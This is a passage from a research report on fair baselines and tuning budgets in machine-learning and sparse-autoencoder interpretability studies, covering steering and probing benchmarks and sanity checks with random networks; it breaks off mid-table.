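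The most direct study of budgets was on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that fool another. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) gave seven variants the same architecture and 100 random settings each on four image data sets, and estimated the best score each would reach at every budget. With enough tries, most variants reached similar scores, and a weaker variant with a large budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget.

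Lucic and colleagues report no evidence that any variant consistently beat the original non-saturating GAN, although in their table the Wasserstein GAN had better average scores than the original on all four data sets. The difference was negligible on handwritten digits but large on faces, where the Wasserstein GAN scored 41.3 and the original scored 55.0 (lower is better). Tuning therefore explains much of the published progress on GANs but probably not all of it.

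*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) showed that identical settings can be unfair in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The researchers trained two algorithms, PPO and DDPG, to make a simulated one-legged robot hop. When the network that chooses the movements had two hidden layers of 64 units, PPO earned an average reward of 2,790 and DDPG 1,632. With layers of 400 and 300 units, PPO earned 61 and DDPG 1,419. Either network size would look like a neutral choice in a paper, but the choice determines which algorithm scores higher.

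They also ran a third algorithm ten times, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so this one split shows that such a difference can occur but not how often.

Averaging over seeds doesn't remove all the noise, because the search for settings is random too. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured this randomness on five tasks by repeating the search 20 times for each of three search methods, with up to 200 tries per search. On average, repeating the search changed the result about as much as drawing new initial weights did, and drawing a new sample of data changed it more. The total variation was about as large as a typical published improvement. They recommend varying as many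 of these sources as possible and claiming that one method is better only if it would beat the other in a large enough share of single runs.

Choosing benchmark tasks after seeing the scores is another kind of search, and it gives a researcher extra tries without training anything. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) examined the scores of 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once.

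Most of these studies are several years old, but the problem has persisted. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, re-tuned 11 optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights during training. Papers had claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. A speedup of 1.4 means AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to reach the loss that the new optimizer reaches with 10 billion.

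Wen and colleagues found that many of those papers used an AdamW recipe with a poor learning rate. Correcting that one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. The paper that introduced Soap was one of the few to tune its baseline separately, and the speedup it reported, 1.4 times, was close to the new measurements.

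Even with careful tuning, optimizer rankings still differ between studies. A parallel study by Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimizers above Muon, which was one of the fastest in the tests by Wen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to batch size, since Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with much smaller batches.

### Choosing settings on the test data

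Researchers normally train on one part of their data, choose settings on a second (the validation data) and report the score on a third (the test data). If they choose settings on the test data, part of the winning score is luck on those particular examples. Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric-learning papers used no validation data.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure how much this practice raises test scores. They tested eight networks on each of five benchmarks, with 30 repeats per network and 30 random settings per repeat. In each repeat they selected one setting on the validation data and one on the test data, then compared their test scores. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, choosing on the test data raised average accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points, and almost half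 of the repeats led to the same setting either way. On MRPC, a smaller data set of paraphrased sentences, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points.

The rankings hardly changed, because every network gained by a similar amount. On each benchmark, at most one pair of adjacent networks swapped places, and the winner stayed the same. Lucic and colleagues chose every GAN variant's settings using test images, but their ranking is probably fairly reliable for the same reason.

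Even with this result, choosing settings on the test data for only one method is unfair. On MRPC, the language model DeBERTa scored 86.2% and RoBERTa scored 86.0% when both models' settings were chosen on validation data. RoBERTa scored 87.1% with settings chosen on the test data, so it would have beaten DeBERTa if it alone had been tuned that way. Fregonara and colleagues give the same warning in general terms. They tested only random search with small budgets, and a search that learns from earlier scores could exploit the test data more.

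Comparing a tuned method with a default one is exposed to the winner's curse, because only the tuned method goes through a search. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines this problem in comparisons of tuned and default language model set-ups, and checks whether the reported gap has the right sign.

### What an equal budget is

The simplest definition of an equal budget is an equal number of tries, but one try can take far longer than another. In the sentiment experiment, training the CNN took 39 seconds on a GPU, and training logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on a CPU. Logistic regression can have 50 tries in the time the CNN takes for two. It reached 39.8% accuracy within 50 tries, while the CNN needed about 16 tries, or ten minutes, to reach an expected 39.5%. Logistic regression is thus the better choice over a wider range of budgets when they are measured in time instead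 of tries.

Equal time limits don't ensure equal tuning. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical tables, gives every model the same time limit but points out that this doesn't make the searches equally thorough, because models differ in how long they take to train and how often their runs fail. Systems can also apply the same limit differently. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compares three systems that tune models automatically. Two treated the budget as a hard limit, but the third, the paper's own, used it only to decide whether to start another round, so it could run over. Reporting the time used would reveal any overrun.

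Human effort is harder to count. Someone who develops a method for months learns which settings work, but the number of tries doesn't reflect that work. Melis and colleagues suspect this is why re-tuning helped the Highway Network less than the LSTM. Popular methods also benefit from what the field has learned about them. Dodge and colleagues note that this knowledge narrows the search ranges, so 20 tries with a well-understood method can be worth more than 20 with a new one. Uncounted effort can therefore favour the baseline as well as the new method.

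Giving every method the same number of tries also puts methods with more settings at a disadvantage. Suppose a run succeeds only if each setting falls in the best fifth of its range. With one setting, 20 random tries have a 99% chance of including at least one success. With three settings, each try has a 1 in 125 chance of success, so 20 tries have only a 15% chance of including one. Matching the 99% would take about 556 tries.

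Lucic and colleagues accept this disadvantage as fair because anyone using the method will face the same search. That is a good argument for someone choosing a tool, but it is less convincing for a claim about which idea is better, since a good method could lose only because its search stopped early. The number of settings can also exaggerate how hard a method is to tune. Wen and colleagues found that four of AdamW's settings needed re-tuning as models and data grew, but only one of Muon's did, the learning rate.

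The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines fairness as a comparable opportunity to perform well, not identical settings. Wen and colleagues applied a similar idea to tuning optimizers. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no single change did, however many tries that took. This rule can miss improvements that require changing two settings together, but it is a better basis for comparing ideas than a fixed number of tries. For choosing a tool on a limited budget, the curve of expected best scores is more useful.

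### Sweeps in interpretability papers

SAE papers usually vary the sparsity setting to get several points for the sparsity-fidelity curve, which is different from searching for the best result at one sparsity level. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports its grids in full, with six values of K for TopK SAEs, five penalties for standard SAEs and 12 combinations for an elastic-net SAE, which has two penalties. Each value of K gives one point on the curve, with one try at each point. The elastic-net SAE has four values of the second penalty for each value of the first. If its curve used the best of each four, the search alone would improve its results by about one standard deviation.

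A similar imbalance can arise when researchers match SAEs by L0. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) sets K directly for TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. For standard SAEs and a sparse-coding method called ConSDL, it keeps the run with the best combined score on two quality measures among those within 15% of the target L0. Those two methods can therefore have several candidates where TopK has one. Their L0 can also be anywhere from 85 to 115 when the target is 100.

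*Beyond SAEs* uses a learning rate of 0.0003 for all its methods unless it states otherwise. Chanin used the same value for the SAEs in the SAEBench audit's training experiments. Sharing a learning rate matters little in the audit, because it compared metrics rather than architectures. In a comparison of architectures, a shared learning rate could decide the result, as network size did for PPO and DDPG. Wen and colleagues found that doubling the learning rate from its best value erased Soap's lead over another optimizer.

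The field has no standard learning rate for SAEs. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) trains SAEs on Pythia-70M with a learning rate of 0.001, while *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses 0.0001 for SAEs on images. Different data and batch sizes may justify the difference, but a reader can't tell without seeing scores at other values. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) gives its SAEs and variational autoencoders different learning rates on one of its artificial data sets. It chose the SAE settings to reach a very small reconstruction error while keeping the encoding sparse, which seems fairer than giving both methods the same learning rate.

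The rule for choosing the best settings matters as much as the grid of settings tried. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) tries five learning rates and five sparsity penalties and selects by reconstruction error on validation data. Because a weaker penalty normally improves reconstruction, this rule favours the least sparse SAE in the grid. *Beyond the Hard Budget* adds a penalty to TopK SAEs and chooses its strength more carefully. It picks the strength with the highest monosemanticity score (how far each feature responds to a single thing), provided that reconstruction is no worse than without the penalty. It then reports most results on separate test data, which removes most of the luck in picking the best of several tries. But the ordinary TopK SAE has no penalty strength to tune, so a fair test would spend a similar number of tries on its other settings.

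Non-SAE baselines need the same attention to tuning. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searches over learning rate and penalty for every SAE setting and compares the SAEs with two older methods, PCA and k-means clustering. PCA has little to tune besides the number of directions. K-means results depend on the random starting points, so several restarts would be a reasonable counterpart to the SAE search.

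Dictionary width can be a condition of the comparison or a setting to tune. Karvonen and colleagues treated it as a condition when they trained every SAEBench architecture at the same three widths. If a paper instead reports its new SAE at the best of three widths and the baseline at only one, the new SAE gains an expected 0.85 standard deviations. This figure assumes that the widths are equally good on average and that their scores differ only by independent noise.

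Tuning a steering method can quickly add up to many tries. Testing five strengths at each of ten layers takes 50 tries, and the best of 50 independent scores lies, on average, 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring layers and strengths tend to give similar results, which reduces this gain. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.75, the gain would halve, but it would still be a large advantage over a baseline prompt that someone wrote once. Researchers have also argued over whether AxBench, a benchmark for steering, set up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fairly.

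Each steering method needs its own search over the strength α, with the same limit on lost fluency. Using the same α for every method can be unfair, because α = 5 moves the activation by 5 if the steering vector has length 1 and by 50 if it has length 10. Even if researchers give all vectors the same length, one direction may damage the model's fluency at a lower α than another. Each method also needs its own search over layers, because a single fixed layer favours whichever method works best there.

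For probes, the main setting is the strength of regularisation, which discourages large weights. A probe on all 2,304 entries of an activation in Gemma 2 2B can overfit a small data set much more easily than a probe on five SAE features, so a weak default would mostly hurt the larger probe. sae-probes avoids this by choosing the strength by cross-validation.

Reporting all of this takes little extra work, since the scores already exist once the search is over. But when Dodge and colleagues checked 50 language-processing papers from 2018, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, while only 10% reported the number of tries and 8% the search ranges. This report has no comparable count for interpretability papers, though several of the SAE papers above give their grids or selection rules.

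When the budgets are known but unequal, Dodge and colleagues point out that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more tries wouldn't change the conclusion, whereas a win for the method with the larger budget could be due to either the method or the budget. If a standard SAE gets five tries and a new variant gets 12, a win for the standard SAE is therefore better evidence than a win for the variant.

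## Labels and feature selection in steering and detection comparisons

A comparison with equal tuning can still be unfair if one method gets labelled examples and the other does not. Probes need labelled texts for training. Researchers train SAEs without labels, but to use one they have to find the feature for their concept among thousands of candidates. They can choose it by reading the features' written descriptions or by checking which feature fires on texts labelled as containing the concept. SAEs lost several prominent comparisons on steering and detection in 2025, and the way researchers picked the features explains only some of those losses.

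### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on detecting concepts and on steering a model towards them. It used public SAEs and two layers each from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, 500 concepts were drawn from Neuronpedia's descriptions of the SAE's own features, and GPT-4o-mini wrote texts expressing each concept. Each concept had 144 training texts, half containing the concept, and about 72 texts for testing detection. To make detection harder, some test texts used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

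To test steering, they had the model answer ten ordinary instructions while they changed its activations. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any rating makes the score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give examples from the same scoring scheme in *Steering LLMs?*. When they steered Gemma with a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered correctly and then warned against excessive drinking. The ratings were 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. When they steered it with a feature for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it produced a guide to Beijing. That scored 0 because the answer ignored the instruction.

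For each steering method and concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on the other five. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Uses labelled texts | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
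| SAE, feature picked by description | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature picked by labels | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | Yes | 0.914 | – |

LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction per concept for both steering and detection. The bag-of-words classifier only counts words and does not use the model.

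Using labels to choose the SAE feature closed about 90% of the detection gap between the SAE and the difference in means, so the SAEs usually had a suitable feature, but choosing by description picked the wrong one. The resulting score of 0.917 is hardly better than that of counting words, which suggests that most of the test texts were easy to tell apart.

Labels did not improve the SAE's steering. Detection uses the SAE's encoder and steering uses its decoder, so a feature that activates on texts about a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. Similarly, the linear probe had nearly the best detection score but steered worse than the SAE. Unequal access to labels therefore can't fully explain why SAEs steered badly. Prompting steered best with only the concept's description and no labelled texts.

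A mismatch between the SAEs and the model is also a weak explanation for the SAEs' poor results. For Gemma 2 2B, Wu and colleagues had to use SAEs trained on the base model instead of the chat version. Matching SAEs existed for Gemma 2 9B, but the average steering score was about the same (0.17, against 0.16 for 2B).

The descriptions are a more plausible cause. Wu and colleagues concede that their result partly reflects the quality of automatic descriptions, which tend to be about single tokens and miss abstract concepts. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, reached a similar view from a separate comparison on four models and ten simple topics, such as coffee and yoga. One feature described as references to coffee was sometimes about beans instead. The logit lens, which treats every token in the model's vocabulary as a feature and so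 needs no descriptions, generally steered better than SAEs, but it can't steer toward a concept that no set of tokens captures, such as answering in French. In this comparison too, prompting beat all the interpretability methods.

### Features picked and named from labelled posts

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of AxBench, in which they used labels both to choose the features and to name them. The labels were topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each SAE feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it fires, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They matched features to tags by F1 score, adjusted so that rare and common tags are comparable. Then they dropped rare tags, along with features that had little direct effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best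 matches.

On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, and far better than the SAEs had. They still did worse than prompting.

Part of the gain comes from a fairer comparison, because the SAEs now had labelled examples of each concept, as LoRA already did. The gain also seems to come from the features and their names rather than from another difference in the set-up. Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions, and these did about as badly as in AxBench. The features their method selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions, so selecting features helped independently of renaming them.

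The method also gained an advantage from how the concepts were selected. In AxBench, the SAE with labels needed a feature for each of 500 given concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched feature. For example, an SAE that scored 0.8 on a tenth of all concepts and 0.1 on the rest would average 0.17 over all of them, but 0.8 over the best tenth. The higher figure is relevant to whether SAE features can affect behaviour at all, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept should expect the lower one.

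The LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not retrain LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the old descriptions, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. Comparing feature steering with prompting is more informative because both used the same tags. Prompting's lead mostly disappeared on the concept rating alone, so the features do bring in the right concept. Feature steering scores lower overall mainly because it makes the answers less fluent or less relevant, and Jørgensen and Hansen call it a form of controlled damage.

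The two papers also disagree about how AxBench chose the steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one value for all features, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose it separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did run a larger search, trying 20 strengths and choosing on 15 instructions at a time, compared with 14 strengths and five instructions in AxBench. The larger search should help a little, for the reasons given in the section on tuning budgets, but the poor scores of the random features suggest that it wasn't decisive.

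The method was tuned on one layer and seven forums. It also worked on a layer left out of the tuning, but it failed on Llama 3.1 8B. Settling the dispute over LoRA would require training LoRA and computing the difference in means on the same tagged posts, then scoring every method on the same tags, including tags without a good SAE feature.

The judge can be wrong about labels too. A feature labeled "cavalry" made Gemma explain an ambiguous sentence about a chicken by mentioning a hungry horse, and the judge gave the output 0 for the concept. The feature may well be about horses, in which case the score was low because the label was slightly too narrow.

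*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) uses labels more extensively. The task is to make a model ask one of seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Morise builds each steering vector from many SAE features, using more than 10,000 example questions for most kinds. On Gemma 2 9B, the vectors did better for five of the seven kinds than a prompt that asked for the right kind of question. Each steering score is the best over 17 strengths and two other settings. A prompt has no strength to tune, so some of the lead may come from the search.

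### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

If descriptions are the weak point, an SAE whose features are easier to describe should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this on 90 SAEs across three models, five architectures and six levels of L0. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score and steering with AxBench's procedure, using 100 of each SAE's own features.

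They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of SAEs, they checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Without ties, the correlation is

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

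A third factor can produce such a correlation. In this invented example, sparser SAEs do better on both scores:

| SAE | L0 | Interpretability | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 50 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| C | 500 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| D | 500 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Interpretability and steering performance rank four of the six pairs of SAEs in the same order and two in the opposite order, so τ is 0.33. But τ is −1 at each L0, so anyone who chooses the more interpretable SAE at either L0 gets the one that steers worse.

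To control for this, Wang and colleagues computed τ within groups of similar SAEs and averaged the results. Judging by the group sizes in their table, each group shares one setting and varies the other two, although they describe the groups as differing in only one. The group with an L0 of about 50, for example, has 15 SAEs from five architectures and three models. The control is therefore only partial. The average τ was 0.33 within models, 0.26 within architectures and 0.17 within levels of L0. The confidence interval for the last includes zero, so differences in sparsity may account for part of the overall correlation. But both scores are noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero, so the true relationship could be stronger than these values indicate.

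Many features hardly steer at all, so Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with selected features. They amplified each feature, measured the change in the model's confidence in its most likely next token, and kept the features that changed it a lot. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. Selecting by output score, an older rule that favours features that make their own associated tokens more likely, gave 0.233 on the 2B model and 0.255 on the 9B. Some of the new rule's gain comes from trying several subsets of features for each SAE and keeping the one that steered best. After selection, τ fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero.

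The selection rule also determines which architecture looks best. These are the steering scores on Gemma 2 9B:

| Feature selection | BatchTopK | Gated | JumpReLU | ReLU | TopK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.161 | 0.122 | 0.113 | 0.140 | **0.174** |
| Output score | 0.369 | **0.389** | 0.157 | 0.177 | 0.187 |
| Change in confidence | 0.353 | 0.143 | 0.258 | **0.393** | 0.300 |

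Each row has a different winner, and the Gated SAEs rank first under one selection rule and last under the other. A paper that compared architectures on steering using only one rule would report a ranking that another reasonable rule reverses.

Jørgensen and Hansen disagree with Wang and colleagues about how much a low L0 matters. Before feature selection, Wang and colleagues found the strongest link between interpretability and steering at an L0 of about 50 (τ = 0.54) and no link at 520 or 820. Jørgensen and Hansen wondered whether AxBench's SAEs had been too dense, but when they compared SAEs with high and low L0, both steered about equally well.

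The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured whether interpretability predicts steering among SAEs with a similar L0, while Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well features steer at different values of L0. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected their features first. In Wang and colleagues' study, selection weakened the link between interpretability and steering even at an L0 of 50, to an uncertain 0.25.

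### Detection with the same labels for both sides

Detection is easier to compare fairly, because both methods can train on the same labelled texts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this on 113 yes-or-no data sets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The data sets later became the benchmark metric sae-probes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, trained on the model's activations. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 features, which they picked using labels, as SAEBench's sparse probing does.

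An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation lacks. SAE probes can only outperform probes trained on the activation itself if the features make the concept easier to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this to happen when data are scarce or flawed, because a few meaningful features leave less room for overfitting.

Their main test asks whether SAE probes improve a toolkit. For each data set, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, once with SAE probes in the toolkit and once without. Here is how the test works on two invented data sets:

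| Data set | Baseline, validation | Baseline, test | SAE probe, validation | SAE probe, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The baseline alone has an average test score of 0.850. When the SAE probe is added as an option, choosing by validation score selects the SAE probe on the first data set and the baseline on the second, and the average falls to 0.845. Choosing by test score instead would give 0.855 and make the SAE probe look useful.

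With plenty of balanced data, the toolkit chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 data sets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these settings. With very few examples, the choice of method is unreliable, so this test could miss a small advantage, but anyone using the toolkit would have the same problem.

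The toolkit test doesn't work when the validation data are misleading, so one SAE probe was compared directly with logistic regression in two further settings. In one, up to half of the training labels were flipped. In the other, the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language. Logistic regression did better on average in both. One feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it hardly responds to the phrase in other languages. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't indicate this limitation.

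Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues show how the choice of baseline could produce such an advantage. When both methods used only the last token of each text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of data sets. They won on 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text while the baselines still used only the last token, and on 8.7% once the baselines could also draw on the whole text. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that SAE probes' advantage repeatedly shrank when they improved the baselines, even though they had wanted SAEs to win.

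One result favoured SAEs. In a standard data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a vote of three language models contradicted about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels did. The two methods were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. The feature is therefore useful for finding labelling errors but no better as a general classifier.

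### Harmful intent and unknown concepts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar negative result in 2025 on a task closer to safety. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, using 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources. Some of the test examples used jailbreaks (tricks to get past a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, they expected probes on a few SAE features to overfit less and so generalize better to the new data.

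Instead, ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new examples. The best single SAE feature did worse, and probes on five or more features came close to the linear probes but lost more accuracy when the data changed. Smith and colleagues checked whether their SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on the model's own chat replies. Further training on such replies helped, but not enough to match the linear probes.

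They also note that their comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. They had found through SAE features that the harmful and harmless training texts differed in formatting, such as whether a text ended in brackets. They removed these differences before training any probes, so the linear probes benefited from a discovery made with an SAE. After this comparison and other disappointing results, the team moved most of its effort away from basic SAE research.

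In the discussion of the post, several researchers objected that SAEs are meant for finding concepts nobody has thought to label, whereas a task with labels begins after that work is done. One commenter added that a model may represent something close to the benchmark's concept of harmful intent rather than that exact concept. A linear probe would then fit the benchmark better, even though the SAE feature could describe the model more accurately.

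Marks, who led the feature-circuit study described earlier, argued that the result is weak evidence about the quality of SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. Marks thinks a fairer test would have a person read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. In the feature-circuit study, this approach removed a classifier's reliance on gender without any gender labels. But deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well, which Marks accepts as a sign that the task was easier than it had seemed.

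The DeepMind researchers agree that discovery is the most promising use of SAEs. But they argue that if SAEs had really found the model's concepts, they should not perform so much worse than a simple probe on a concept people care about, and convincing successes should be easier to find. This is a reasonable argument against the original hope that SAEs would provide a complete list of a model's concepts, but not against using them to generate ideas that people then check by other means.

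There is little reason to avoid labels for a concept that someone can already name, since 144 generated examples cost less than one cent at the prices in AxBench. Supervised methods can also cover as many concepts as an SAE. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 directions for 16,000 concepts, but they took the list from the descriptions of an SAE's features, so the supervised method still depended on an unsupervised one for its concepts.

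Claims about discovery also need baselines, which are hard to set up in hindsight. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find that AI-written texts in one data set tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. They then showed that logistic regression could have led to the same conclusion, because it responds most strongly to punctuation, but by then they knew what to look for. A fair test would give SAEs to one group of researchers and ordinary probes to another, tell neither group what is wrong with the data, and compare how many find the flaw.

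## Dependence on the model and data, and controls with random networks

The baselines in the last section were other methods tested on the same model. Researchers also run controls, in which they apply the same method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, or replace the directions the method found with random ones. They then compute the same score. If a method scores 0.85 on a trained network and 0.84 on a random one, the 0.85 is no evidence that the method found anything the trained network had learned, though it may have.

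### Saliency maps and edge detectors

Controls of this kind became well known through work on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency methods, which produce maps of the important pixels. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only guess on new images, so a map that explains what a classifier learned about its classes should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

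Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the first test because their maps stayed the same however many layers were random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a map could easily conclude that the classifier had recognised the bird.

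For some other methods, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. Suppose a map gives four pixels the importances 4, −3, 2 and −1, and the map from the randomised network gives them 4, 3, −2 and −1. The rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values but 0.2 for the signed values. Integrated gradients showed a similar discrepancy. The bird remained visible in its maps after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

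A method can also fail a control with random networks because the test images are uninformative. When a picture contains a single object, a map of that object's edges looks right whether or not the network has learned anything. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network, so it passed.

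### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of those models. One version had the weights from before training. Two others had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, but one kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) and the other replaced them. For another comparison, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token's embedding. A language model described 100 features per SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing.

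In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with noise scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose explanation scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

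A random network can score well because it still processes each token consistently. The word "papers" always enters as the same vector, and random layers turn that into another recognisable vector. An SAE can learn a feature for it, and the description "the word papers" is easy to score. One feature in the untrained 6.9B model matched this description. If the input vectors are replaced with fresh noise, the same word has a different vector each time, so the SAE has no consistent pattern to learn.

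To detect this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the feature's activation that falls on a given token. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy H of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 2.1. The average entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. In the 6.9B model, only the trained version had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Explanation scores therefore did not reflect this difference between the SAEs.

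Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar control for SAEBench on Pythia-1B and got a more reassuring result. SAEs on the trained model scored significantly higher than those on the random network on most metrics, with TPP as the exception. They advise caution in interpreting this comparison, because most of the metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model. TPP, for instance, measures drops in probe accuracy, and probes on a random network start from a much lower accuracy.

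The results are mostly compatible. Many SAEBench metrics test for particular concepts, such as a person's profession, and training should help a model represent those. Fuzzing gives a high score to any feature that is easy to describe, including one for a single word. The remaining disagreement is over explanation scores, which Heap and colleagues found to be similar for trained and random models even on Pythia-1B. Sample size may explain some of it. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across features, a gap between two SAEs has to be about 0.04 to be statistically significant with 100 features each, but only 0.013 with the 1,000 that SAEBench uses. A gap of 0.02 would then be significant in one study but not in the other. It would also be too small to matter much, since an untrained model would get nearly the same score.

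Results on a trained model more easily exceed those on the random control when single tokens don't already express the concepts. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing transformers, where SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. No single chess move means "knight fork", whereas a rare word often corresponds to a concept by itself.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

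In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- a frozen decoder, in which the dictionary directions are random and only the encoder learns
- a frozen encoder, in which random directions determine what each feature responds to, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn
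- a soft-frozen decoder, in which each dictionary direction starts out random and has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point

They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
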